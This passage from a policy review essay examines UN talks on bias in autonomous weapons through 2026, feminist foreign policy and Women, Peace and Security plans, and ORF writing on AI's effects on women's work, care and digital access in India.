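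Under the draft, states should also conduct legal reviews, repeat them when a change significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, and consider voluntarily exchanging their practices. This would partly address Mohan's complaint about closed reviews, although states could still withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Unlike Article 36, it would also apply to India. But all of these clauses use "should". In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots called for turning this part of the draft into legal requirements.

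### The cuts of September 2026

The group held its last session under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed elements that states had to preserve, including human control, realistic testing, predictability and reliability, but did not list bias.

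The ICRC proposed a prohibition that would do more to prevent gendered targeting than the bias clause. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. No army could then lawfully use an autonomous weapon to target people of either sex, including men of military age. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Civilians near a tank could still die, and software might still undercount them. The chair's draft contained neither rule.

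On 3 September the chair circulated a revised version. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records that Armenia welcomed that the text still included safeguards on reliability and bias. Switzerland warned that any further deletions could jeopardize the whole package.

The next day, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a longer summary from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that they removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. They made these changes in a closed meeting, without cameras or civil society observers.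 Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

These accounts do not list the bias clause among the cuts, but they do not confirm that it survived. Even if it did, the loss of the reliability requirement weakens it, because an army would have less reason to measure how often a weapon makes mistakes, and without that measurement it cannot compare the mistakes for women and men. The group adopted the report by consensus that day, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting.

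### The Seventh Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, where states disputed whether to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

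The outcome gives the group two more years, until 2028, to work on an instrument by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the instrument's legal force is still undecided. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. States that want gender named in the text therefore have another chance, but they need the agreement of every government that objected before.

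India joined the consensus, and according to both accounts of the final night, the reluctant parties were Russia and the United States. But India has been cautious for years. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the subject belonged with the expert group in Geneva, where the two-year extension keeps it.

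Moving the talks out of the CCW would not guarantee a mention of gender. Mohan notes that the Belén Communiqué, which Latin American and Caribbean states adopted in February 2023, does not mention gender bias either. A veto by the large military powers cannot explain that omission. The meeting was hosted by Costa Rica, which she names among the countries that speak up most about gender in the expert group.

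### Feminist foreign policies

Mohan suggested two other ways to bring gender into the rules. One is for more countries to adopt a feminist foreign policy, which makes gender equality an aim of diplomacy, security and aid. She expected such policies to lead the expert group to pay more attention to gender. Only a few countries had one, but she thought the idea was gaining support because Spain, Libya and Germany had adopted it in 2021.

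Feminist foreign policy was also already losing support. Sweden, which announced the first such policy in 2014, abandoned it in October 2022, ten months before her brief appeared. Germany's next government dropped the label in 2025. In November of that year, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said he would not describe his country's foreign policy as feminist, although equality remained an aspect of it.

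The link between these feminist policies and the talks was weak to begin with. Mohan lists Canada, the Philippines, Ireland, Panama and Costa Rica as countries that kept raising gender in the expert group, but only Canada had declared a feminist policy. A government that drops the label may therefore well keep its position on biased weapons. The consensus rule is a greater obstacle. More sympathetic countries would raise gender more often, but they could not outvote a single government that wanted the word removed.

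### National plans on women, peace and security

Mohan also proposed adding military AI to the "binding national frameworks" of the Women, Peace and Security (WPS) agenda, the national action plans that governments use to carry it out. More than 100 countries had such a plan when she wrote. The agenda consists of UN Security Council Resolution 1325, which urged states in 2000 to give women a full part in preventing and resolving conflicts, and the resolutions that followed it.

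Most national plans for the Women, Peace and Security agenda are not "binding". Mohan writes more accurately in *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda*, a 2025 UNIDIR factsheet, that the Security Council "encouraged" countries to implement the agenda through national plans. A plan is normally a statement of government policy, which a later government can rewrite or let lapse. A parliament can require a national strategy by law, as the US Congress did in 2017. India, where ORF is based, had no plan in 2023, so the proposal could not be applied there immediately.

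Few governments have used their plans as she hoped. By December 2024, over 110 countries had adopted nearly 200 plans, of which only 15 mention technologies such as cybersecurity and AI, according to the factsheet. The total includes successive plans from the same country, some written long before military AI was under debate, so the count understates how many governments might include it today. Regional organisations did somewhat better. NATO, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Southern African Development Community and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe all mention such technologies in their plans.

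Most of the references concern other problems, such as online harassment, digital abuse and women's access to technology. Only a few plans mention AI, and some of those promise to correct bias so that people can adopt AI systems they trust. The factsheet has a similar emphasis, covering satellite images that could reveal violence against women, deepfakes used against women who defend human rights, and data gaps that could exclude people from aid after a war. Its list of obstacles omits both of the targeting errors that led Mohan to propose using the plans.

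## Women's work, care and access to AI in India and the Global South

*The Future of Work in India* (Chapman, Saran and colleagues, 2018) reports on a survey about technology and jobs that ORF conducted with the World Economic Forum. ORF rarely collects its own data in its work on women and technology, but for this survey interviewers met the leaders of 774 companies in 14 places across India, in textiles, retail, finance, and transport and logistics.

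A third of the companies had needed more staff because of new machinery and industrial technology in the previous five years, while 19 percent had cut staff. But women made up less than a tenth of the staff at 71 percent of the companies, and 30 percent employed no women. Thirty-six percent of companies said they preferred to recruit men, and 11 percent wanted more women.

Women made up 26 percent of recent hires in the job roles that had grown most. Chapman and colleagues say this is lower than India's female labour force participation rate of 27 percent, but that rate is the share of women who work or are looking for work, not women's share of the labour force. If 27 percent of women and nearly 80 percent of men are in the labour force, women make up about a quarter of it, so these companies were hiring women roughly in proportion.

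The survey is weak evidence about AI. Its "industrial technology" ranged from hand-held power tools to machine learning, and no more than 13 percent of companies in any of the four industries used machine learning. It also counted companies, not jobs, and layoffs at one large factory could outweigh the hiring at a dozen shops. The sample covered only formal companies, although by the report's own figures 98 percent of Indian retail was informal. Samantroy and Chatterjee (2026), in *Women and Future of Work in India*, a study for the government's V.V. Giri National Labour Institute, put the share of India's working women in informal jobs at over 91 percent.

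In *Automation and female employment in India*, another ORF contributor argued that women must transform their skills to keep up with automation. ORF's *Rewriting the Rules* (2019) gives one reason many cannot: on average, 66 percent of Indian women's work is unpaid, compared with 12 percent of men's.

### Mulla on women in companies

Naghma Mulla, who runs the EdelGive Foundation, wrote for ORF in 2024 about women in corporate careers. *Inclusive digital policies are key to mould women leaders* warns that AI and automation put 180 million women worldwide at high risk of losing their jobs, a figure from the International Monetary Fund. Samantroy and Chatterjee also cite this figure and date it to 2018, so it predates the language models that now do much office work.

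Mulla also cites a study in which hiring algorithms copied human recruiters' preference for men, though later tests of language models have had mixed results. Her most useful evidence is a survey by Amazon Web Services and Gallup in nine Asia-Pacific countries, which found that men were more likely than women to be promoted after digital training. She therefore wants companies to tie courses to promotion and pay, offer them in flexible formats, and involve women leaders in designing them.

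Her business case is weaker. She cites McKinsey's finding that companies with the most women in leadership are 48 percent more likely to outperform financially than those with the fewest. This is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to promote women.

### Automating housework

Sharon Sarah Thawaney of ORF's Kolkata office wrote ORF's fullest essay on AI and care, *Leveraging AI for a Gender-Responsive Care Economy*, which ORF Middle East republished on 7 March 2026. She argues that care systems in much of the Global South are underfunded, informal and dependent on women, so AI will probably deepen inequalities unless governments intervene.

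Thawaney takes most of her background figures from UN agencies. The International Labour Organization (ILO) reports that women do 3.2 times as many hours of unpaid care work as men, and that 81 percent of the world's 75.6 million domestic workers are in informal jobs. The World Health Organization expects a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. UNICEF estimates that women and girls spend 200 million hours a day collecting water.

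She writes that AI could automate "up to 40 percent" of household labour within a decade. This would free time for households, but paid domestic workers would lose their income. The estimate matches one by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*. They asked 65 AI experts how much of the time people spend on each of 17 unpaid household tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The experts could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's responses, with anonymous explanations. On average, they expected that 39 percent of the time could be automated within ten years.

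The 65 experts worked in the United Kingdom or Japan and answered in 2020 and 2021, so their ten-year forecasts run to about 2031. Thawaney writes "up to" 39 percent, but the figure is an average, not a maximum. The experts expected 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care work. Among individual tasks, they expected 59 percent for grocery shopping and 21 percent for the physical care of children. Individual experts' averages ranged from 9 to 72 percent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of what technology could do, not what households will buy.

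That difference matters in India, where labour is cheap. Several of the experts named cost as the real obstacle to automation, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that low female wages may be one reason Japanese households bought few dishwashers. A man in Bengaluru who paid 100 rupees (about a dollar) an hour for household help, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, had little reason to buy a robot.

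But low wages do not always protect women's jobs. Counterview's *Automation cuts women's jobs by 80% in Ahmedabad construction industry* (2025) reports on a study by two Indian labour organisations. The study concerns building machinery, not AI, but it shows how quickly manual work can disappear when employers mechanise. A contractor can spread the cost of a machine over many building sites, whereas each household would have to buy its own. Indian domestic workers are therefore probably safer for now than Thawaney suggests. Women who migrate to richer countries for domestic work may be less safe, a risk Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention.

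Automation would also save time mainly for families who can afford the machines. A cleaner who loses hours of paid work would still have her own cooking and washing to do.

### Women who are offline

Thawaney's most pressing concern is the gender digital divide, the gap between women's and men's access to and use of digital technology. She argues that women without internet access cannot get the new jobs that AI creates and so remain in work that it threatens. She writes that women's use of mobile internet trails men's by 14 percent across low- and middle-income countries, leaving around 885 million women excluded.

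Both numbers come from *Progress closing the mobile internet gender gap stalls in LMICs* (2025), a summary of the yearly report by GSMA, the mobile industry association. The gap between women and men accounts for only part of the 885 million, since many men are offline too. GSMA estimated that 235 million fewer women than men were online.

The figures have since improved. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) puts the gender gap in mobile internet use at 12 percent, and reports that 595 million men were also offline. In South Asia the gap fell from 32 to 25 percent in a year. Even if the gap closed everywhere, about 600 million women would still be offline, and they would need cheaper phones and better coverage as much as gender policy. The cheapest internet-enabled phone cost 24 percent of a woman's monthly income in 2024, compared with 12 percent of a man's.

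Getting online also does not guarantee a good job. Some of the work AI creates is labelling and checking data. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) describes this as skilled work that leaves workers easy to replace. The labour scholar Kai-Hsin Hung told BehanBox that caste and gender hierarchies determine whose labour is treated with dignity.

### Domestic help by app

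Thawaney doubts that platforms will make care work more formal by putting it on record, as some people hope. She gives the example of India, "where platforms such as Uber offer domestic help on demand". Uber does not appear to offer this. Its Indian website lists rides, food delivery, business services and freight. Fortune's *Uber planning TaskRabbit-like service, suggests code discovered in iPhone app* (2023) reported that a developer had found code for a chores service in the company's app, but that Uber had not committed to launching one. Thawaney may have been thinking of the phrase "Uber-style apps", which the London think tank ODI used in a study of domestic work in developing countries.

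India's main companies for booking domestic workers by app are Snabbit, Urban Company and Pronto (Agarwal, *Are Snabbit, Urban Company, and Pronto fighting India's next app war?*, 2026). They are growing fast. Pronto's daily bookings rose from 2,500 in October 2025 to 22,000 in March 2026. But the companies still account for a small part of the occupation. Eastern Eye's *Tech startups reshape India's domestic work sector with app bookings* (2026) reports that Snabbit has 20,000 registered workers, out of about 30 million people in informal domestic work.

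The evidence on pay is mixed. Heena Bibi, a Snabbit worker interviewed by Eastern Eye, earns around 45,000 rupees a month, about three times what such work usually pays. The man in Bengaluru paid Urban Company 100 rupees an hour. At that price, a worker would need 450 hours a month to earn as much as Bibi, even if she kept all of it. Earnings like Bibi's must depend on higher prices or on investors' money. The India Forum's *Should One Even Consider Making Domestic Work Part of the Gig Economy?* (2025) notes that Urban Company launched its service at an introductory price of 49 rupees an hour, and argues that such apps undermine workers' struggle for fair wages.

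*Platform 'glitch as surprise'* (2021), a study based on interviews and focus groups with women domestic workers in the Delhi region, describes how some of the main companies in an earlier wave of these apps made too little profit and had to change their business or close. If that happened again, women who had given up regular employers for an app would have to find new employers.

Evidence about working conditions supports Thawaney's argument better than her Uber example does. BehanBox's *The App Fixes the Hour* (2026) follows a woman in Mumbai who receives an offer on her phone for a two-hour cleaning job, with no details about the size of the home or what needs cleaning. She has to accept or refuse without knowing how hard the work is, whereas a cleaner who visits the same family every day would know. Thawaney also warns of algorithmic discrimination on these platforms, but gives no example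 of it.

### What the data leave out and what they reveal

Thawaney thinks AI systems may undervalue care because labour and economic datasets undercount unpaid and informal work. She supports this with a 2024 UNESCO study in which language models linked women with domestic roles. That study shows stereotyping, which is a different problem, since a model without stereotypes could still rely on figures that leave out unpaid work.

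India's time-use survey, which Samantroy and Chatterjee cite, found that women spend around five hours a day on unpaid domestic work. UNDP's *Who cares?* reports government estimates that value women's unpaid work at 15 to 17 percent of GDP. People who build AI systems may still use only employment figures. For example, a program that assessed loan applicants by their recorded earnings would not count the work of a woman who looks after three relatives.

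Thawaney's last concern is privacy. Devices and apps that help with care can record people's health and a household's daily routines, and domestic workers and the people they look after have little say over who sees or sells this information. She gives no example of such harm, but the concern is reasonable because a live-in worker cannot easily avoid a camera in the home where she works.

### How exposed women's jobs are

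Thawaney concentrates on homes, but the newest estimates place the greatest risk in offices. According to 2025 ILO figures cited by Samantroy and Chatterjee, generative AI could affect one in four jobs worldwide. In high-income countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs are at high risk, compared with 3.5 percent of men's. Women are more exposed because many of them do clerical work, and generative AI can do tasks such as drafting letters but not physical work such as washing floors.

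Far fewer women work in offices in India than in rich countries, so the immediate threat from AI to Indian women as a group is probably smaller. But the jobs at risk are ones that educated women might otherwise move into. Only 27.2 percent of urban women were in the labour force in 2023–24, compared with 74.9 percent of urban men.

Samantroy and Chatterjee are more hopeful than Thawaney about platforms, which they think could help women who have household duties or cannot travel far. They cite a forecast that automation would displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million by 2025. They credit it to the World Economic Forum's 2025 report, but it comes from the 2020 edition and does not cover the coming years.

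NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, is more optimistic still. *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, which it published in October 2025, proposes a national mission called Digital ShramSetu to bring AI and other new technology to India's 490 million informal workers. Voice-based programs would help people who cannot read, short courses would teach workers new skills, and smart contracts would pay them automatically once someone had verified their work. The customer would presumably verify a cleaner's work, so there would still be disputes over pay.

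NITI Aayog agrees with Thawaney and with Samantroy and Chatterjee that unpaid care keeps women from paid work and training, and that informal workers need social protection. It aims to raise women's participation in informal work outside farming from 15 percent to 42 percent by 2047. But unpaid care is not one of the five core challenges in its plan, and the eight types of worker it studied in depth include home healthcare aides but not domestic workers. It also measures productivity by GDP per hour, which excludes unpaid work, so this benchmark illustrates Thawaney's point about data better than the language models do.

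### Childcare, training and rules for platforms

Thawaney recommends subsidised childcare, flexible work and accessible training. Of these, childcare has the best evidence. The Mozambican preschool programme that Jain described drew more women into paid work, though results from one programme in rural Africa may not hold in an Indian city. *Re-imagining the Care Economy* (Ravi, Nikore and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the prime minister's economic advisers, also treats care as infrastructure. India was aiming for 17,000 publicly funded crèches by 2026, according to *Building Care Economies for Gender-Inclusive Growth* (2026), the programme of an ORF event in May. The organisers still planned to discuss which models work at scale.

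*The Skilling Imperative in India*, an ORF issue brief (Kumar 2022), found that training programmes struggled to recruit women and to keep them in courses and in later jobs. This supports Mulla's and Thawaney's view that training should lead to a particular job or promotion. It also suggests that childcare has to come first, since a woman with no one to mind her children cannot attend even a well-designed course.

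Thawaney wants platforms to teach digital skills, share out tasks fairly and be open about pay, but she does not say who would enforce this. India could build on its Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, which requires platform companies to contribute 1 to 2 percent of their turnover to social security for gig workers. This could help workers in sickness or old age, but it does not require an app to tell a cleaner what a job involves before she accepts it.

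She asks for clear rules on consent for care data, limits on what companies collect and use, and extra safeguards for children, older people and informal care recipients. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers much of this but exempts data that individuals process for personal or domestic purposes, so it may not protect a cleaner whose employer films her at work.
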